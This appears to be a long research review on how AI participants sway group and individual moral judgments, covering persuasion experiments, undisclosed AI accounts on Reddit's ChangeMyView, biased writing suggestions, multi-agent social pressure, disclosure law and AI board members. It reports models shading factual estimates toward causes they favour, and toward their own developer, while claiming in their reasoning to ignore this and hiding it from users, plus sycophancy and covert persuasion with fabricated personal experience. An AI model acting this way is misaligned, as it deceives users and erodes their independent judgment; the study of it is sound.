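After the polls, opinions were less spread out and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed. After the AI conversations, the gap was unchanged and opinions were slightly more spread out, though not significantly more so than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a model that agrees with each user does less to bring opponents together than another citizen would, but they didn't test this.

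The six models had similar effects on people's views, even though participants liked some of them much more than others. If so, using AIs from different companies wouldn't make a hundred panels' judgments much more independent of each other. But there were only about 43 people for each model on each topic, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between models.

### Values that enter through the facts

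An AI can also influence a verdict without giving any moral advice. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues studied cases where a model's values affect its answer to a factual question against the user's wishes, often without the model disclosing it.

In one test, a user asked a model for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no bet was mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimate should favor the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6.

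Claude models often adjusted their estimates until the total fell on the good side, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. Gemini and Qwen models more often reported the bet's influence in their reasoning. Most models did not mention this influence in the answers users would read.

Part of this may be sycophancy, because a user who mentions a good cause presumably hopes to support it. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. In another test, which largely avoids this problem, a user was choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid, less interesting one, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the new job was at Anthropic, their developer, than when the user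 would be leaving Anthropic.

Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. They also describe many of the biases as small. Nobody has yet looked for the effect on an ethics panel, but it could easily occur there. If a member asks how likely the first patient is to recover, an AI that favours treating him could give a figure from the high end of the plausible range. The members would then apply their own moral views to that figure, and no moral advice from the AI would appear in the minutes.

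The researchers could detect the bias only by comparing many answers to slightly different versions of a question, whereas a panel would normally see only one answer. Even with that comparison, the researchers couldn't tell whether any particular answer was biased.

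## Does it matter whether members know they are hearing an AI, or who set its position?

A panel that can't detect a bias in an AI's answer might still discount the answer because of its source. To do that, the members need to know that an AI is speaking, who chose the position it defends, and whether one operator controls several of the voices. Experiments suggest that knowing only that an AI is speaking protects people very little.

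### Hidden accounts on ChangeMyView

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, even slightly. Over about four months, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

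In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to that person. The researchers' draft paper reported that tailored replies earned deltas 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Replies from a model trained on comments that had won deltas earned them 9% of the time.

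The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Users had not agreed to take part, and some had confided in AI accounts they took for real people. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The claim that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people therefore rests on an unpublished draft and a loose comparison. The human figure includes hasty replies, while the models wrote a full argument every time. A delta is also a public statement, so it doesn't show what the poster privately believed. The tiny gap between tailored and untailored replies is easier to trust because both came from the same experiment, and it suggests that profiling the posters added little.

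The experiment can't show how much the concealment contributed, because no account was labelled as an AI. But concealment clearly allowed influence through claims of personal experience, which an honest AI could not make. A trauma counsellor's report of what her patients went through is evidence, but a language model has no patients to report on. A label would have exposed such a report as false, even if it left every general argument intact. On an ethics panel, a hidden AI could claim to have nursed people who waited too long for treatment. The panel might not notice, since only about a quarter of the students in Jin and colleagues' experiment realised that their teammate was an AI.

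### What a participant loses by being seen as an AI

An AI's operator may have a reason to hide that it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points, worth real money, in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle a round by holding the same division for ten seconds, and they could leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but each saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", and nobody knew their own label. The analysis covers 2,234 people, about 9% of whom said afterwards that they had doubted the AI labels.

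In groups with both labels, the supposed AIs earned about 18% less per round than the supposed humans (£0.73 compared with £0.88). They were included in the final agreement slightly less often (83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap came from the worse terms they got when they were included. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals gave the supposed human an average of 3.3 points and the supposed AI 2.4. The supposed AIs received less even when all three players accepted the deal, so a record of unanimous agreement would not show the difference. The gap was nearly twice as large when supposed humans outnumbered the supposed AI, as humans would on most panels.

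Players might have reasoned that a machine has no use for money. To test this, Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AIs were acting for people who had delegated their decisions to them. The gap hardly changed (£0.148 compared with £0.160 for independent AIs), although the data don't rule out a modest difference. Someone who sends an AI to a meeting may therefore get less than if she had gone herself.

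These players could communicate only by proposing divisions, so the supposed AIs could not give reasons. When people read reasons, the label seems to matter much less. In the advice experiments of Krügel and of Landes, naming an AI as the source made little or no detectable difference to how much people's judgments shifted. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests that arguments people would ignore from a human may seem more credible from an AI. That could happen in politics, where people often suspect a human opponent's motives.

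These results may be compatible. A reader can judge an argument without deciding how much its author matters, but someone dividing a budget has to decide that. An AI on the ethics panel might therefore lose a negotiation over how many cases of each kind to approve and still persuade members about the case in front of them. Members might also ignore the AI, as one of the seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment said he had done. Reading the advice was part of the task in the advice experiments, while a group in conversation can move on without considering what the AI said.

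Labeling an argument as AI-generated also doesn't show whether it is true. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes research in which AI arguments packed with information were the most persuasive, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. A panel that knows the survival figures came from an AI still has to check whether they are right.

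### Biased suggestions and useless warnings

An operator can also influence a panel through its members' own writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues asked people to write about political issues with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions toward one side, such as the left-leaning position on the death penalty or genetically modified organisms. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) reports that the writers' attitudes shifted toward the assistant's side, and that telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

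Similar suggestions had less effect when presented as static text, so the information in them can't fully explain the effect. Brauer and colleagues found that people's attitudes become more extreme when they state them repeatedly. Something similar may happen when a writer accepts a suggestion, because she has put the view forward as her own. This may also be why the warning failed, since a person who knows that the assistant leans one way still can't tell which of her sentences she would have written without it.

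Many people expect to be harder to sway. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on her grant proposals and doesn't worry about its influence because her "mind is active". Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, reports that politically biased chatbots swayed people of either party after a few exchanges, but that knowing more about AI may reduce the effect. People who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in many ways, though, so teaching a panel about AI might not protect it as much.

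Suppose a member of the ethics panel drafts her opinion with a biased assistant and reads it to the others. They hear the assistant's position from a trusted colleague, and no AI is listed as a participant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) studied AI suggestions in live political discussions among 557 people, who could change groups between rounds. Some received suggestions that fitted their own stance, and others received ones that took their group's perspectives into account. They report that AI help with messages changed the structure of the groups, which means its effects reached beyond the people who used it.

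### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People in the writing experiments did a short task on a topic outside their jobs. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a test on professionals. The company asked 50 analysts to use its coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend either expanding or ending the programme.

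Each decision had two defensible answers, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For example, the analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. Such choices are partly about what matters, much like a panel's choice between recovery and waiting time.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which answer the AI agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew they were working with an AI but not that anyone had assigned it a side.

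They chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. In the full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin express this as an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the difference between 86% of people choosing an option when the agent favours it and 14% choosing it when the agent favours the alternative.

The AI's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance in a group this small (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. It is plausible that the earlier decisions shaped the recommendation, because the choice of what to measure often determines which option the evidence appears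 to support. For example, if an AI persuaded the ethics panel to compare survival rates, the panel might choose the first patient without the AI ever arguing for that patient.

When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI doesn't reveal its full influence. Krügel and colleagues' findings with trolley problems agree with this.

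Experienced panel members may be harder to sway. The analysts knew the statistical method but not agriculture, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had chosen one, which means many analysts probably had no opinion to give up. Still, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

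No analyst learned about the coin flip before deciding, so the study can't show whether knowing about it would have helped. Learning that nobody had set the agent's position would not have helped much, because the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs when the researchers ran it without an assigned side.

### One position, several voices

An operator who wants a position to look popular can have several agents argue for it. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* reports an experiment by Song and colleagues at the National University of Singapore. Ninety-four people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which they knew were AIs. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Everyone saw the same arguments, because the three or five agents took turns presenting what the single agent presented alone.

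People moved about half a point toward the agents on a six-point scale when three agents opposed them, but 0.16 points away when only one did. The content was the same in both cases, so the number of speakers must have caused the difference, unless it was chance. The effect was significant on the topic of video games but absent on self-driving cars.

| Share of participants | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
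|---|---|---|---|
| Said opposing agents had changed their opinion to some extent | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Found opposing agents' arguments convincing | 32% | 27% | 37% |

Adding agents increased the pressure people felt but didn't clearly make the arguments more convincing. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* interprets this as normative influence without informational influence. People may reasonably discount agreement among several AIs because they assume the AIs draw on the same data, but they still felt outnumbered. One participant compared the group to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI".

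Some of the pressure may have come from the host, a separate agent that ran the discussion. Participants recalled it pointing out that the other agents all agreed, and one said that hearing this "for a split second made me feel like an outsider". A facilitator that announces who agrees with whom could have the same effect on a panel. Age may also explain some of the rise in the second row. The people who met five agents were about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group the younger ones tended to report more pressure.

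Five agents did not move opinions significantly further than one. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025) attributes this to reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to decide. Some people probably did react this way, but the evidence that five agents are too many is weak. People who faced five were the most likely to say they had changed their minds, and opposition from five did not make views significantly more extreme than opposition from one or three. Three agents don't always persuade people either, since Lee and Lee's united majority hardly moved people on questions of value.

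Simulated groups can also influence what people are willing to say. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which people chatted with AI agents playing their coworkers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chat that leaned conservative or liberal. Allowing for people's own politics, those in the conservative chats took positions further to the right than those in the liberal chats. This comparison doesn't show whether both kinds of chat moved people or only one did. The difference was also in stated opinions, which the researchers suggest may differ from what people privately believe.

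Together these findings show how an operator could make a minority of one look like a majority. Suppose four members of the ethics panel favour the second patient and one favours the first. If the panel's software adds four AI participants that all support the first patient, five participants in the chat now support the first patient and four support the second. A member who was about to speak for the second patient now seems to be in the minority, although four of the five people on the panel, including her, favour that patient.

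The averaging model from earlier illustrates the possible effect. With a susceptibility of 0.9, a single AI moved its panel from 20 to past 50 after eight rounds, and eventually to 58. If three AIs each receive the weight the single AI had, opinions pass 50 after two rounds and settle at 78.

Additional copies of one AI model add hardly any evidence. Suppose five advisers are each right 60% of the time about whether a patient will recover. If they err independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Group members who treat the copies as independent will be more confident than they should be.

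### What the law makes operators disclose

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with concealment. Article 50, which the Act made applicable from 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An ethics panel that checked and signed an AI-written opinion before publishing it would probably fall under that exception.

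California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It prohibits hidden bots that deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election, and the election provision doesn't cover a hospital panel's vote.

Rules like Article 50 can prevent an AI from passing as a trauma counsellor, and they give a panel the chance to refuse an AI participant or check its claims. They don't cover a member who reads out an opinion that an AI drafted for her, because her colleagues never interact with the system. The duty to identify an AI also doesn't require anyone to say who chose its position or whether three agents have the same operator. The Act separately bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, but that ban probably wouldn't apply to an agent that makes an honest case for one side, as Anthropic's did.

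Song's participants and Anthropic's analysts knew they were talking to AIs, and many were swayed anyway. More specific disclosure might work better. If members learned that an insurer had written the AI's instructions and would save money if the first patient were treated, they would have a reason to distrust that recommendation rather than AI in general. None of these experiments tested such a notice, and the failure of warnings about biased writing suggestions is discouraging. Learning that three voices belong to one operator should at least let members count them as one. In the averaging example, that would lower the panel's final opinion from 78 to 58, which is still on the AI's side.

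## How long does the influence last?

Suppose the ethics panel's AI argues that the chance of recovery should decide who gets the treatment, and a member who favoured the second patient changes her mind. She might still hold her new view when she fills in a private form a few minutes after the meeting, or when she is asked about the same two patients a month later. She might also give more weight to recovery in a different decision, such as how the panel allocates intensive-care beds.

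Most experiments on AI and moral judgment, including those by Jin and Parisi, ended with the private form. Venerina and colleagues suggested that an AI's influence may outlast the session, but they did not test this. The few researchers who re-tested moral judgments weeks later studied people who had talked to an AI one-on-one.

### How long influence from other people lasts

In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu measured how quickly ordinary conformity fades. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 photographed faces on an eight-point scale. After each rating, they saw a number that was supposedly the average rating of 200 other students. It matched their own a quarter of the time and was otherwise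 one to three points higher or lower. The students rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months.

Students who returned within three days had shifted toward the supposed average. The researchers found no sign of a shift among those who returned after a week or three months, and concluded that other people's ratings had changed the students' private opinions, but only briefly.

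These students saw 280 numbers, with no reason given for any of them. A panel member who hears an argument about one patient can remember the argument and use it to work out her new view again, even if she forgets what the others thought. Three days is therefore a poor estimate of how long a moral argument's influence lasts, though it is a better guide to what happens when someone learns only which way the group leans.

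Dissent from a minority sometimes has no visible effect at first but changes people's views later. Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny’s Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory*, call this delayed change a common but not universal finding. In Moscovici's conversion theory, the delay occurs because people need time to think the dissenter's position through. Alvaro and Crano offer a different explanation, which they call the leniency contract.

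The process begins with a dissenter who belongs to the group and whose opinion doesn't threaten the group's existence. To avoid conflict, the other members hear the dissenter out and argue back only weakly, on the tacit understanding that they won't change their minds. But because they haven't really rejected the message, it affects other opinions that they associate with the topic. If those opinions change so much that they no longer fit the members' original opinion on the topic, that opinion may change too. Alvaro and Crano cite a 1998 study by Crano and Chen as evidence for this last step.

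Two experiments support the earlier steps. In 1987, Juan Antonio Pérez and Gabriel Mugny gave 165 Spanish schoolgirls a text in favour of abortion, which most of the girls opposed. When the text supposedly came from a minority of women, it did not clearly change the girls' views on abortion, but it made them more liberal about contraception, which the text had not mentioned. Alvaro and Crano later gave university students an argument against allowing gay people to serve in the military. When the students thought it came from a minority of fellow students, they did not change their opinion on gay people serving, but they became less favourable to gun control. They had not realised that the two opinions were connected.

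If an AI dissenter worked in this way, an experiment that ended with the vote would miss its influence, which is a reason for caution about the studies in which an AI left individual verdicts unchanged. But the leniency contract applies to members of the group, and Alvaro and Crano expect people to dismiss outsiders on matters of opinion. They think outsiders may even have an advantage on questions with a correct answer, because an outsider's agreement is independent of the group's biases. So a panel that regards its AI as an outsider might accept its forecast of the first patient's recovery but forget its view that recovery should come first.

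### Moral judgments two weeks later

The larger of the two follow-ups is the first study in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, which 124 people completed. They judged 20 dilemmas alone, and a week later they discussed each one with a version of GPT-4o before judging it again. The AI always argued from moral rules with some people and from outcomes with the others. Two weeks after the discussions, everyone judged the same dilemmas alone again.

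In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do enough good that the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the act would do so little good that both principles oppose it. Comparing the two sets gives each person a utilitarian score, U, and a deontological score, D:

U = (share of harmful acts rejected when both principles oppose them) − (share rejected when the principles conflict)

D = (share rejected when the principles conflict) ÷ (1 − U)

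Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both principles oppose, and six of the ten on which they conflict, has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. The division is needed because a person who follows outcomes in a given dilemma never applies a rule. The table shows standardised scores, where zero is the average across all sessions.

| Score and type of AI | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
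|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, rule-based AI | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, outcome-based AI | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, outcome-based AI | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian score, rule-based AI | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Within each group, the rule-based AI's effect on deontological scores kept 72% of its size after two weeks, and the outcome-based AI's effect on utilitarian scores kept 81%. But every participant talked to an AI, so these figures include any change from judging the same dilemmas three times. Comparing the two groups removes that change. By this measure, 57% of the difference the AIs had created in deontological scores remained, as did 83% of the difference in utilitarian scores.

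The paper concludes that a shift toward outcomes lasts better than a shift toward rules, but the evidence for this is weak. Deontological scores fell by 0.23 (p = 0.017) and utilitarian scores fell by 0.16 (p = 0.116). Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two were similar in size, and the reported tests compare each fall with zero, not with the other fall.

The paper also treats the lasting change as a sign that people had internalised the AI's principles, but they may instead have remembered their answers. Each person had discussed every dilemma with the AI for about two and a half exchanges, committed to a verdict, and then faced the same dilemmas two weeks later. Deutsch and Gerard's students became much harder to sway once they had written an answer down. A similar commitment could preserve a verdict reached under an AI's influence, even after the person had forgotten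 the reasons for it.

The other follow-up is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Participants in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight everyday acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 to 9. After rating four of the acts, they spent five minutes discussing each with a chatbot that secretly tried to change the rating. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Of the 53 participants, 47 rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

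When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the chat and was 6.81 at the follow-up two weeks later. The further drop of 0.17 points was not statistically significant, and ratings of the acts that nobody had discussed fell by the same amount over the same period. Compared with those acts, the chatbot's effect was about 0.47 points both times, so it lasted but did not grow, although the paper describes it as growing stronger.

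Even that may overstate the lasting effect, because of how the chatbot chose its side. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it always pushed toward the middle of the scale. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. This can't easily explain the immediate change, since people would remember a number they had chosen five minutes earlier. After two weeks, though, it could make a faded effect look as if it had lasted. The acts in the control condition started near the middle on average, so they are little help in estimating the size of this regression. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled it out. A more convincing test would have the chatbot sometimes argue for strictness when the first rating was above 5.

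Their experiment and Huang's differ in too many ways to support their suggestion that an AI's influence may outlast influence from people. Conformity disappeared within a week in Huang's experiment, but that experiment gave people an average rating of a face, while theirs gave people five minutes of argument about a moral question.

### Why lasting changes in factual belief are a different case

Some evidence on other kinds of belief suggests that AI persuasion can last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

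A conspiracy theory makes claims about what happened, and the AI could answer those claims with evidence. Someone who learns why a piece of supposed proof is mistaken will probably still know it two months later, and can look it up if in doubt. The AI's case for giving priority to recovery contains no comparable fact to learn, so a panel member can remember the whole argument and still decide on another day that waiting time matters more.

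Group members keep talking to each other after the AI has gone. If only one member changed her mind, the others will keep giving her reasons to change it back. But each member may take the new view for the group's own if most of them changed their minds together, because each will hear it from the others. In the face-to-face groups that Keshmirian studied, the shift in the joint ratings no longer appeared in the private ratings by the end of the session. So a group's influence on its members can be shorter-lived than an AI's influence on a person in a private chat, and nobody knows how the two combine.

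### Carry-over to new cases

A lasting change in how members weigh recovery against waiting matters more than a lasting answer about one pair of patients. The second study in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* tested for this kind of change, but only within one session. It divided 274 Americans among the rule-based AI, the outcome-based AI and no AI. After the 20 dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the AI had not discussed, including legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation.

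The study used mediation analysis to estimate how much the rule-based AI lowered support for each policy by raising people's deontological scores. On a seven-point scale, this effect was about half a point for abortion rights, 0.43 for compulsory organ donation and 0.22 for euthanasia. These estimates don't show that overall support fell, because the same AI also lowered people's utilitarian scores, which could have affected their ratings separately.

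In the Hong Kong experiment, participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, which the chatbot had not been instructed to change. Overall, these ratings shifted a little right after the chats, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for strictness, however, the ratings rose significantly only at the follow-up. This resembles the delayed change on a related question that Alvaro and Crano describe. But this result comes from at most 26 people and is one of several comparisons (p = 0.039), so it could easily be chance.

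Neither study tested people on new moral cases after a delay. It is therefore still unknown, even for people who talk to an AI alone, whether it can change how they judge new patients a month later.

### Weeks with the same AI

A panel that uses an AI would usually hear from it at every meeting. Repetition could strengthen the AI's influence, or members could learn its habits and start to discount them.

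*Out of sync*, which followed 17 student teams for five weeks, found that responses to an AI teammate can change at different speeds. Students seemed to adapt their language to the AI's manner from the first weekly chat. Their ratings of its helpfulness rose and fell with how much it contributed that week, and their prior trust in AI made no detectable difference. Their view of their own teamwork changed more slowly. Teams with the supportive AI at first rated their collaboration lower than teams with the questioning AI did, but by the end they rated it higher (p = 0.015).

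The supportive AI may have gradually helped its teams work together. But the students on those teams rated it less helpful in every session, and one called it an "annoying cheerleader". The teams that found their AI least helpful also reported the most improvement (r = 0.64). The researchers point out that the students may have bonded by putting up with it. Either way, studying only the first meeting would have led to the wrong conclusion about the fifth.

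The study didn't measure moral judgments or group decisions. The AI was also present throughout, so the results can't show whether any effect would have lasted after it left.

### Keeping the AI's words

Members might drop the AI's verdict but keep describing cases in its terms. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, by Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, tested whether people keep using an AI's wording in a later conversation without it. In the first of two experiments, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints. It suggested warm, empathic replies for some participants and formal ones for others. Each participant then spent about five minutes describing the work to an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

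People who do the same task will share some vocabulary whatever the AI writes, so the researchers compared each person's speech with the AI messages that person had seen and with messages that someone in the other condition had seen. An average utterance shared 3.00 words with the first set and 2.79 with the second. The AI's style thus added about one shared word in every five utterances, a small effect but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019).

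In the second experiment, 20 teams tried to work out the rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests while a voice assistant played recorded hints. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned and became slightly more likely to use its names for the puzzle's main features. When the hints were useless, teams largely ignored those names but still picked up its words for minor objects such as gems. Most participants did not consider the assistant part of the team.

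The researchers say they did not follow language over days or weeks, so the interview shows only that an AI's wording can last for a few minutes and reach a listener who never saw it. Words could matter more on an ethics panel than in a puzzle. If members start calling the first patient "the higher-benefit candidate", anyone who supports the second seems to be arguing against benefit. But a panel can use a phrase for years without agreeing with the view it came from.

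### Decisions that outlast the opinions behind them

A group's decision can remain in force after everyone who made it has returned to their earlier opinion. Suppose the AI wins over one member of the panel, which then votes three to two for a general guideline that the patient with the better chance of recovery gets the treatment. If the guideline decides 40 cases a year and comes up for review after three years, that member's vote affects 120 cases, even if their change of opinion fades within a week, as the change in the students' ratings of faces did.

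Once she changes her mind back, three of the five members oppose the guideline, but it stands until someone proposes to reopen it. If the panel's rules require four votes to amend a guideline, the three can't repeal it, even though they could have blocked its adoption. A small, temporary influence can therefore have a permanent result if it comes when the group votes.

Precedent can have a similar effect without any formal rule. A panel that treated one patient because of a better prognosis will find it awkward to refuse the next patient with the same claim, since it owes both of them consistent treatment. Members who join later may take the earlier decision as evidence of what experienced colleagues thought, in which case the AI's informational influence reaches them indirectly. They may not be able to tell this from the record, since people who follow an AI's advice, like Anthropic's analysts,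 often don't mention it when they justify their choices.

Forms and procedures can make an AI's framing last even longer. If the AI suggests that every application should state the expected gain in survival, and the hospital adds a box for it, later panels will see that number for every patient. They won't see a number for what a patient has lost by waiting unless the form also asks for one.

An AI's influence is easier to correct in a written guideline than in a member's mind, because an outsider can read the guideline, object to it and have it changed. A member who has come to care less about waiting may not know that her view has shifted. People also tend to scrutinize guidelines more closely than single verdicts. How long an AI's influence lasts in an institution may therefore depend more on how often the institution reviews its rules than on what anyone remembers.

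### An experiment that would measure durability

To measure this, experimenters would need to randomise whole groups. Some panels would discuss a set of cases without an AI, some with an AI arguing for recovery, and some with an AI arguing for waiting. Comparing the two AI conditions would show whether members had moved in the direction the AI argued for. The panels without an AI would show how much of the change comes from discussion alone. A fourth condition, in which a person makes the same arguments, would test whether an AI's influence lasts longer than a colleague's.

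Every member would answer privately before the discussion and again after one month and three months. Only a randomly chosen half should also answer right after the discussion. If those members later stuck to the AI's view more than the others did, part of what seemed to be the AI's lasting influence would come from their having committed to an answer in writing.

The later questionnaires would repeat some of the old cases and add new ones. A few of the new cases should raise the same conflict in another setting, such as whether a council should house the family that has waited longest or the one that would benefit most. Ideally a different organisation would send the questionnaires, so that members don't try to be consistent with what they said on the panel.

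Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If the AI's effect on private answers after three months is a quarter of a standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 250 independent people in each condition. Members of the same group resemble one another, so with groups of five and a modest correlation of 0.1 between members, the number rises to about 350. If a fifth of the participants drop out, as in the first study of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, each condition needs nearly 90 groups. Parisi and colleagues ran 225 groups in one study, so four conditions of this size would be demanding but possible.

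With little extra work, the same experiment could test whether the AI's influence persists through written rules. Each panel would write a one-page guideline at the end of its meeting. The experimenters would then give these guidelines to new groups that had never interacted with the AI and record how those groups decided the next set of cases.

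## Should a committee give weight to an AI's moral opinion?

Experiments can measure how much an AI changes a committee's moral judgment, but not how much it should. A few organisations have already given an AI a formal place in their meetings, and so far they have mostly asked it about business.

### Where AIs already take part

IHC, an Abu Dhabi investment company, made an AI called Aiden Insight an observer on its board (IHC, 2024). Aiden comments during meetings but has no vote. Most of its listed duties concern data, risk and strategy, but one is "ethical and compliance monitoring". This probably means checking the company's conduct against laws and policies, since IHC gives no example of a moral question for Aiden to answer. Aiden first attended a board meeting in May 2024, according to Zawya's *IHC's Aiden Insight sets a new benchmark*. A second version, still an observer, attended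 the meeting on first-quarter 2025 results, according to Middle East AI News's *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a digital independent board member that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The agenda of its first meeting covered nine months of the fund's results and some large infrastructure projects, according to the government statement *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). SKAI has taken part in six meetings, according to the fund's *Annual Report 2025*.

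These were business votes. Some may have involved moral questions, because the board also reviews production safety, but the fund doesn't describe SKAI as judging what is fair or permissible. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven human members, so SKAI could turn a four-to-three decision into a tie. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would set SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn the wording.

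SKAI's legal position is unsettled. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* reports that the fund told the stock exchange SKAI was an independent director, but the fund's own board page lists only four independent directors, all human. Birchall reports that the financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a 2026 draft listing document for the state railway, calls SKAI an "additional member on a pilot basis". Omirgazy's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Kazakhstan's president criticised ineffective boards at the fund and gave the government a month to prepare reforms. The pilot may therefore not last in its present form.

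Votes like SKAI's are rare. Directors more often use AI before a meeting, as at Lloyds Banking Group, where an AI agent helps with agendas and analysis. Birchall also describes a director who asks an AI to argue against every acquisition, and boards that have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which would give the AI a good deal of power even without a vote.

In research ethics, the AI's role is mostly clerical. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could identify a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese research protocols and consent forms. A committee could use such a summary before its own review. The AI doesn't vote or recommend approval, but it affects which risks the members notice first.

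*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier and colleagues, 2022) presents a proof-of-concept program that recommends for or against a treatment by weighing benefit, harm and the patient's autonomy. It leaves out justice, the principle a hospital panel needs when two patients compete for one treatment. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on written cases about patient autonomy, and *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) uses written cases to audit how much models' recommendations differ.

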